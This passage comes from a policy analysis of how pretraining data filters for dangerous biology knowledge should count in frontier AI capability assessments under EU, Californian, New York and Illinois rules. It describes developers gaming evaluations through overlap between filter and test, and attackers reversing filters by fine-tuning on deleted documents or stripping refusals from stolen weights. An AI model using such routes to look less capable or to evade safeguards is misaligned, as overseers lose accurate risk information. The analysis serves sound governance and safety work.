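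The better reading is that a model must be inferior more generally, not just in biology, so a virology filter alone would not exempt it. Comparing only biology would make little sense for deciding on security, because a thief would also get the model's hacking skills. The broader reading also fits the chapter's rule of interpretation, under which its provisions should serve the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

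### The Commission's own tests

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access a provider may have to give. This can include the weights, source code, hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would track the tests.

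The regulation does not mention unfiltered versions of a model. The Commission or its appointed experts might be able to fine-tune a filtered model themselves if they had the weights and the terms of the access decision allowed it, but they would still need suitable data. Providers must give access to "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation requires, which would be hard to read as covering documents filtered out of the training data. The Commission has a separate power to request information, which might let it ask about those documents, but the answer would not give it an unfiltered model to test.

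### California's SB 53

The EU code names filtering as a mitigation, but the frontier-model duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) do not mention it. Most of those duties depend on the size of the training run or the company, as the table shows.

| Duty | What triggers it | Can a filter change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model; report critical safety incidents | More than 10^26 operations in training | No, except for a model very close to the line |
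| Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments for the public | The same compute, plus annual revenue above $500 million | No, with the same exception |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The same compute and revenue | No, with the same exception |
| Apply the mitigations described in the framework | Usually the developer's own capability thresholds | Yes, by lowering the model's score |

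The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving training to a later stage. Compute used to retrain a filtered model on the deleted documents would count too.

Only the last row depends on assessed capability, and the law gives developers a lot of freedom there. A large developer must describe how it defines thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" and how it applies mitigations "based on the results" of its assessments. The law sets no thresholds and does not specify which version of a model to test. The California State Assembly noted in its analysis of an earlier draft that the bill did not prescribe particular standards for developers' safety plans. The law also does not give outside evaluators a right to a helpful-only model, but developers must describe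 how they use third parties and report how much those parties were involved.

Developers assess whether a frontier model "has" dangerous capabilities, which most naturally refers to a model that exists, so the law's wording favours the as-trained score. The attacker-reachable score is also reasonable, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers storing a model as well as deploying it, and stored weights can be stolen and retrained. Because a model that nobody trained has no capabilities, the counterfactual score has the least support in the text.

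It is also unclear whether a filter counts as one of the mitigations. If mitigations must follow from an assessment, filtering happens too early to be based on an assessment of the same model. But because the framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, the text seems to allow a company that finds dangerous biology knowledge in one model to respond by filtering the data for the next.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model outputs if that information is already public, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model. If an unfiltered model would only repeat published virology papers, filtering them out does not reduce the risk the law covers. Filtering does reduce that risk if learning from the papers would let the model give help that public sources don't, such as working out why a novice's experiment failed.

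Training a full-size unfiltered counterpart is the most direct way to measure a filter's effect, but it would create the more dangerous model that the filter was meant to prevent. Under the law, the counterpart would be a second frontier model, so the developer would have to apply its framework to it and keep its weights secure. Giving outside testers access to the counterpart would not count as deployment, because the law excludes access given mainly for evaluation.

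Large developers must comply with their published frameworks and may not make materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, so a framework's wording can have legal consequences. If a company promised to test models before applying any safeguards, and then tested a model whose training data it had filtered for safety, a critic could argue that it had broken the promise. The company could reply that "safeguards" usually means refusals and classifiers in this context. The law protects reasonable statements made in good faith, so the company might well win.

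### New York and Illinois

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle capability thresholds, while California's law requires them only to describe how they "approach" them. A detailed description should show whether a company applies its thresholds to the filtered model, but the provision on thresholds does not explicitly require that information.

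Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies to check whether their existing governance and documentation can be used to comply with the new law. If companies reuse these, the ambiguities in today's frameworks would carry over into the documents that New York requires. The act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules, which it could use to resolve these ambiguities, for instance by requiring developers to state whether they filtered the training data before a capability test.

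Illinois's SB 315 uses similar triggers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, it is modeled on California's law and places heavier obligations on developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million. The firm also cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections hold, the compute threshold will cover many models that are no longer at the frontier, and separating dangerous models from the rest will depend more on developers' own capability assessments.

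The main difference is an annual independent audit of large developers' compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois governor signed the act on 6 July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) covers how developers' frameworks address risk assessment and mitigations, and what access auditors have, but does not mention data filtering. An auditor who checks a developer against its own framework will have to decide what phrases such as "before mitigations" mean for a filtered model, and two auditors could reasonably decide differently. If the framework defines such a phrase poorly and the developer has followed the definition faithfully, an audit can't correct it.

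### Voluntary commitments and guidance

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading AI companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". They also agreed to consider how well their mitigations work when they assess risks. The commitments list two examples of mitigations: security for unreleased weights and changes to a system's behaviour. They do not mention filtering or specify which version of a model to test.

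The commitments include assessing risks before and during training, where appropriate. A company could therefore estimate what a planned model would learn from the full dataset, decide that the risk was too high, and filter the data before training. The estimate would serve as a forecast of the counterfactual score. But a company could also satisfy the commitments by testing only the finished model.

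The second *International AI Safety Report* reviews evidence for governments and imposes no duties. It places data cleaning in the first stage of development, so a safety filter would normally be part of preparing the data. The filter may also be a safeguard, since one step can serve both purposes.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* defines risk mitigation by its effect, as measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. Taken literally, this definition would include a quality filter that happened to remove virology papers, but the purpose test excludes such a filter. NIST's general risk framework could help auditors apply the purpose test, because it recommends that organisations specify why they are developing a system and what its requirements are. A developer following this advice could also record the purpose of its filter.

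The UK's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs who led the drafting of the EU chapter observed. It contributes through research, including the protein-model experiment, in which researchers trained matched models and restored the deleted data. Neither the EU chapter nor California's law explicitly requires developers to take either step.

Older risk-management standards may offer a way round the timing problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adapts a process from the ISO 31000 standard in which assessors identify existing controls along with the sources of risk, then analyse how serious the risk is, and mitigate it last. A developer following this order could list a data filter as an existing control, rather than a later mitigation, before testing the model, and then say how much of the low score it attributes to the filter.

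## Credit for filtering: incentives, double counting and disclosure

If a developer lists its data filter as an existing control, someone still has to decide how much credit to give it and at which point in the assessment. This decision will influence what developers do, because a lower capability score can spare them expensive security and deployment safeguards.

The hypothetical company has a biology threshold of 60. Its model scores 48 as trained, would have scored 72 without the filter, and reaches 63 when an attacker adds a search tool and a little fine-tuning.

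### What each definition rewards

If the as-trained score of 48 determines the company's duties, filtering frees it from those that start at 60. This is a large reward for a measure that takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their training compute to run the filter. Some reward is desirable, however. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes private developers' incentives to build robust safeguards for open-weight models as limited, and relief from these duties would strengthen them.

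But the reward depends on the score, and a company can lower a score without making its model much safer. It could delete the papers a public benchmark draws on and leave in others that are just as useful to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues drew their blocklist from the WMDP project's documents and then tested their models on WMDP's questions. They are open about targeting the benchmark instead of working out which biology is acceptable. This is reasonable in an experiment, but if security duties depended on the result, the overlap between filter and test would make a low score hard to trust.

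The overlap can also happen without bad intent. SecureBio gives developers lists of dangerous topics to filter and also tests their models. If its test questions followed its lists closely, the tests would mainly measure whether a developer had used the lists.

A single threshold can also reward a small reduction in capability more than a large one. A company whose unfiltered model would score 62 can escape every duty by lowering the score three points. A company whose unfiltered model would score 95 gets no relief for lowering it 30 points, although its filter probably does more good.

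Defenders of the as-trained score can reply that these are faults in the tests and thresholds. Evaluators can keep their questions secret and set practical tasks, and frameworks can increase duties gradually. A model also deserves a lower score if filtering really removed knowledge from it. This defence is good for a closed service that offers no fine-tuning or search, but much weaker for published or stolen weights, which an attacker can retrain.

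If the threshold is applied to the counterfactual score of 72, the company gets no credit for filtering, however well it works. The company also has to train the unfiltered model it chose not to build, or estimate that model's score. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that experiments on pretraining data can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. A company might sensibly skip the filter and spend the money on classifiers.

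Training the unfiltered model would also create the security risk that the filter was meant to avoid. Bowen and colleagues discuss a milder form of this objection, that making a helpful-only copy outside the normal training process could expose a company to theft. They answer that good security and restricted access can manage the risk, but this answer is less convincing for a full-size unfiltered model.

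The best defense of the counterfactual score is that the company can get credit for filtering later. Crossing the threshold only starts the safeguards assessment, where a filter can count just as refusals do, and a company with a strong filter might need fewer other protections. This defense works for deployment decisions but often fails for security, because some frameworks, including Meta's, set security measures directly from the pre-mitigation rating. The company would then get no credit for the filter as a protection against theft, where filtering has its clearest advantage over refusals.

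With the attacker-reachable score of 63, a developer gets credit for a filter according to how well it survives an attack. But a developer can get a lower score by attacking its own model weakly. *Open Technical Problems* warns that without common tampering tests, developers may have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Outside testers with a stated budget would reduce this problem, though they cost money and need access to the weights. On incentives alone, this definition seems the best of the three, as long as the developer doesn't choose both the budget and the attacks.

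### Counting the filter twice

Double counting could easily happen in the two-stage process that the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes. Developers test capability first, then assess mitigations, including data filtering. Some developers estimate how far their mitigations reduce risk "compared to an unmitigated baseline". A company that filtered its data before the capability test might use the test result as its baseline and then credit the filter again as a mitigation. The Forum doesn't recommend this.

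The mistake requires a filtered model that still crosses the threshold, as Muse Spark did.

In a hypothetical example, a company asks 1,000 novices to work through a mock version of an attack and counts how many more succeed with its model than with the web alone. The unfiltered model would produce 80 extra successes. The filter halves this to 40, which is still above the company's threshold of 30. Refusals and classifiers then prevent 90% of the remaining successes. The company will release the model only if at most 3 extra successes remain.

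| Method | Starting point | Credit for the filter | Credit for refusals and classifiers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the unfiltered model | 80 | Halves the number | Removes 90% | 4 |
| Start from the filtered model | 40 | None, because the 40 already includes it | Removes 90% | 4 |
| Count the filter twice | 40 | Halves the number again | Removes 90% | 2 |
| Never count the filter | 80 | None | Removes 90% | 8 |

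The first two methods are both correct, and they show that the model is over the limit. Counting the filter twice makes the model appear to be under the limit, so the company releases a model that it should have held back. Leaving the filter out makes the model look twice as risky as it is. To avoid both errors, the company should start from a model that has every safeguard except those it is about to credit.

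Multiplying the effects also assumes that the classifiers work equally well on both models, which may be false. If the filter has removed the most recognisable virology, the remaining dangerous answers may look more like ordinary biology and be harder for a classifier to catch. Suppose the classifiers and refusals stop 90% of successes with the unfiltered model but only 80% with the filtered one. There would then be 40 × 0.2 = 8 extra successes. The company can measure the combined effect by testing the complete product, and the Forum describes testing safeguards individually and in combination.

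UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has proposed a five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse. Whichever process a company follows, it would help to list the safeguards already in the model before crediting new ones.

The company also needs a separate calculation for each kind of attacker. Someone who steals the model can remove the refusals and run it without the classifiers, so the company should give neither safeguard any credit against a thief. If the thief then retrains the filtered model and raises the number of extra successes from 40 to 65, the filter has prevented 15 of the original 80. Crediting the filter with preventing 40 would be a mistake even though the company counted those 40 only once.

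### Different scores for different decisions

Filtering still limits what a model can do after its weights are stolen, but a thief can remove refusals. The relevant score for security is therefore the attacker-reachable score with a thief's budget, which is 63 in the example if that budget covers only search and light fine-tuning.

That score also depends on where the company keeps the documents it filtered out. If they are stored on the same network as the weights, a thief could take both and would not have to search for training data. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but, out of caution, not the data they had filtered out. A company that wants credit for its filter should protect the filtered documents about as carefully as the weights.

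For a public service without fine-tuning, the relevant score is the 55 that customers can reach with search. It is uncertain how much a filter helps once a model can search. Human experts are better than novices at finding specialist answers on the web. *Open Technical Problems* suggests that the same may be true of models, but says there was no known direct test on large models. If it is true, a model that never learned virology might be bad at searching for it.

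A provider can also give different customers different tools. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could let trusted users' models consult a database of dual-use knowledge while blocking it for everyone else. The same weights would then need two deployment scores, and the score for ordinary customers would be weak evidence of what the trusted users' version can do.

To forecast risk, a company needs to know how its models' scores would have changed without filtering. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safeguards vary in how long they take to put in place, and that some organisations use risk forecasts to plan ahead. Suppose three generations of the company's models would have scored 45, 58 and 72 without filtering, and the company filtered only the third. Its recorded scores would be 45, 58 and 48, which hide the continued rise in unfiltered biology capability. If the filter failed on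 the fourth model, that model could score in the eighties when the company had no safeguards ready.

The company also needs to know whether filters work better or worse as models grow. O'Brien and colleagues call for research on this trend so that developers can estimate how well filtering will work on more capable models.

A single number can serve all three purposes if every plausible score is on the same side of the threshold. Here the threshold is 60 and the scores are 63 for security, 55 for deployment and 72 for forecasting, so a single number won't work. Using 72 for everything is cautious but imposes deployment safeguards that this service may not need. Using 55 leaves the model weights underprotected and gives forecasters a false trend.

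A company that reports three scores could choose whichever one suits it, so its framework should specify in advance which score governs which decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies already apply thresholds so unevenly that outsiders struggle to understand the risks and the companies' choices. It adds that companies often leave out safety margins. A margin is especially important for the counterfactual score because that score is usually an estimate.

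### The 2025 proposal to report results before and after mitigation

Bowen and colleagues proposed in March 2025 that frontier companies report test results from both before and after mitigation. They reviewed what companies were publishing at the time and found that few reported both:

- OpenAI came closest, with detailed comparisons of its o1 model before and after mitigation.
- Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without stating how often it refused, and did not report results for the safeguarded version.
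- Google reported only post-mitigation tests for Gemini 1.5, although customers could fine-tune two versions of the model without restrictions on the data.
- Meta summarised its CBRN tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence that did not identify the version tested. In separate cybersecurity tests, its models "without guardrails" still refused some requests.
- DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no detailed results of either kind.

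Independent evaluators, including METR and the UK institute, had mostly tested versions with the safeguards on. Some companies have since become more open. Meta's reports on Muse Spark, for example, cover both a helpful-only version and the finished product.

Bowen and colleagues tested four models to show why both results matter. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, which the released models almost never refused to answer. They treated the scores as a lower bound on pre-mitigation capability. To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe.

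| Model | Accuracy | Share of dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release. With that limit, OpenAI might safely offer o1 as a service but would have to protect its weights, and Claude and Gemini might be safe even as open-weight models. If the limit is 80%, all four might be fit to deploy. Bowen and colleagues present these cases as illustrations, and 39 questions are too few to support much more.

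Using questions that models rarely refuse keeps refusals from lowering the scores, but it doesn't remove the effect of a data filter. If a filter had lowered Claude's or Gemini's chemistry score, the test result and the advice about open weights based on it would have been the same. That advice would have been unsafe if the filter was easy to reverse. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but they can't rule it out.

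Bowen and colleagues recommend testing a model's dangerous capabilities before mitigation, its refusals after mitigation, and how easily attackers can get around the mitigations. They want companies to publish at least whether a model crossed each threshold, and to give the details confidentially to government safety institutes, which would publish summaries. They would make disclosure to government mandatory and give government agencies access to pre-mitigation models.

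The proposal does not discuss data filters. The third kind of test could easily be extended to include attempts to restore the deleted knowledge. Extending government access would be harder, since a company may have no unfiltered model to hand over.

### What developers disclose about filters

Frontier developers that mentioned filtering in 2025 did not report its effect on capability, and O'Brien and colleagues found no precise details of what the developers had filtered, how, or how much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards.

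*Open Technical Problems* examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025. Developers mentioned choosing data for safety in six cases, two of them in no more than three sentences, and some of the passages were about later training rather than pretraining. The researchers stress that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, so the count only measures disclosure.

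Missing details about filtering also hold back research. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed a lot of knowledge, while OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment suggested that filtering had little benefit. *Open Technical Problems* suggests that the details of a filter probably matter, but notes that model documentation often omits how much data the developer removed and how much compute it used for filtering. It recommends that developers be open about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

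*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* considers data-level measures valuable only if they reduce risk reliably and demonstrably. It leaves open how to turn them into effective controls when some capabilities are much easier to filter out than others, and assigns that problem to developers' data teams, safety researchers, outside evaluators and safety engineers. It also warns that documentation can increase transparency without reducing risk, so describing a filter at length does not replace testing it.

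GovAI's August 2026 survey of misuse safeguards reviews filtering under the same headings as monitoring and access control: current practice, implementation, evidence, limitations and research priorities. Developers could reasonably use the first four headings to describe their own filters.

Outsiders also need a way to check what a developer tells them. In principle, cryptographic "proof of training" could show that a developer had left certain data out, but *Open Technical Problems* judges that this would take too much computation for large models. A more practical option may be to let assessors work inside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends this for risks that depend on internal systems and practices. A data filter is a good candidate because most of the evidence is in the company's own records.

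Publishing a filter's full details would be unwise, because an attacker could use a list of deleted papers as a reading list. Complete secrecy is also a problem because, as the title of *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) suggests, methods for controlling what a model knows can also serve censors. If a developer publishes the subjects it filtered, readers can at least see whether the filter targeted weapons or something else. The developer could share the blocked terms, sample documents and detailed attack results through the confidential channel that Bowen and colleagues propose.

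### What an assessment of a filtered model should report

An assessment that supports all three decisions would need the following items, some of them in confidence.

| Item | Reason for reporting it |
|---|---|
| The subjects the filter targeted, and why | Readers can distinguish a safety filter from a quality filter or censorship |
| How much data it removed, its estimated error rates, and what replaced the deleted text | A leaky filter may do little, and a change in the amount of training could explain part of the effect |
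| The version tested, and every safeguard still active in it | "Without safeguards" may mean only without refusals and classifiers |
| The score with refusals removed, with and without search and other tools | Customers may be able to look up what the filter deleted |
| An estimate of the unfiltered score, with its method and margin of error | Forecasters need the underlying trend, and the company needs to know how much depends on the filter |
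| The best score after attacks, including fine-tuning on the deleted documents, with the budget and methods used | Weight security and open release depend on how hard the filter is to reverse |
| Any sources or topic lists shared by the filter and the tests | A filter tuned to the tests can lower the score more than the danger |
| The point in the risk calculation where the filter earns credit | Readers can check that the company counted it exactly once |
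| Where the deleted documents and any models trained on them are, and who has access | A thief who obtains them can skip much of the work of restoring the knowledge |
| The changes that would require a new assessment, such as offering fine-tuning or dropping the filter | The scores apply only to a particular model and form of access |
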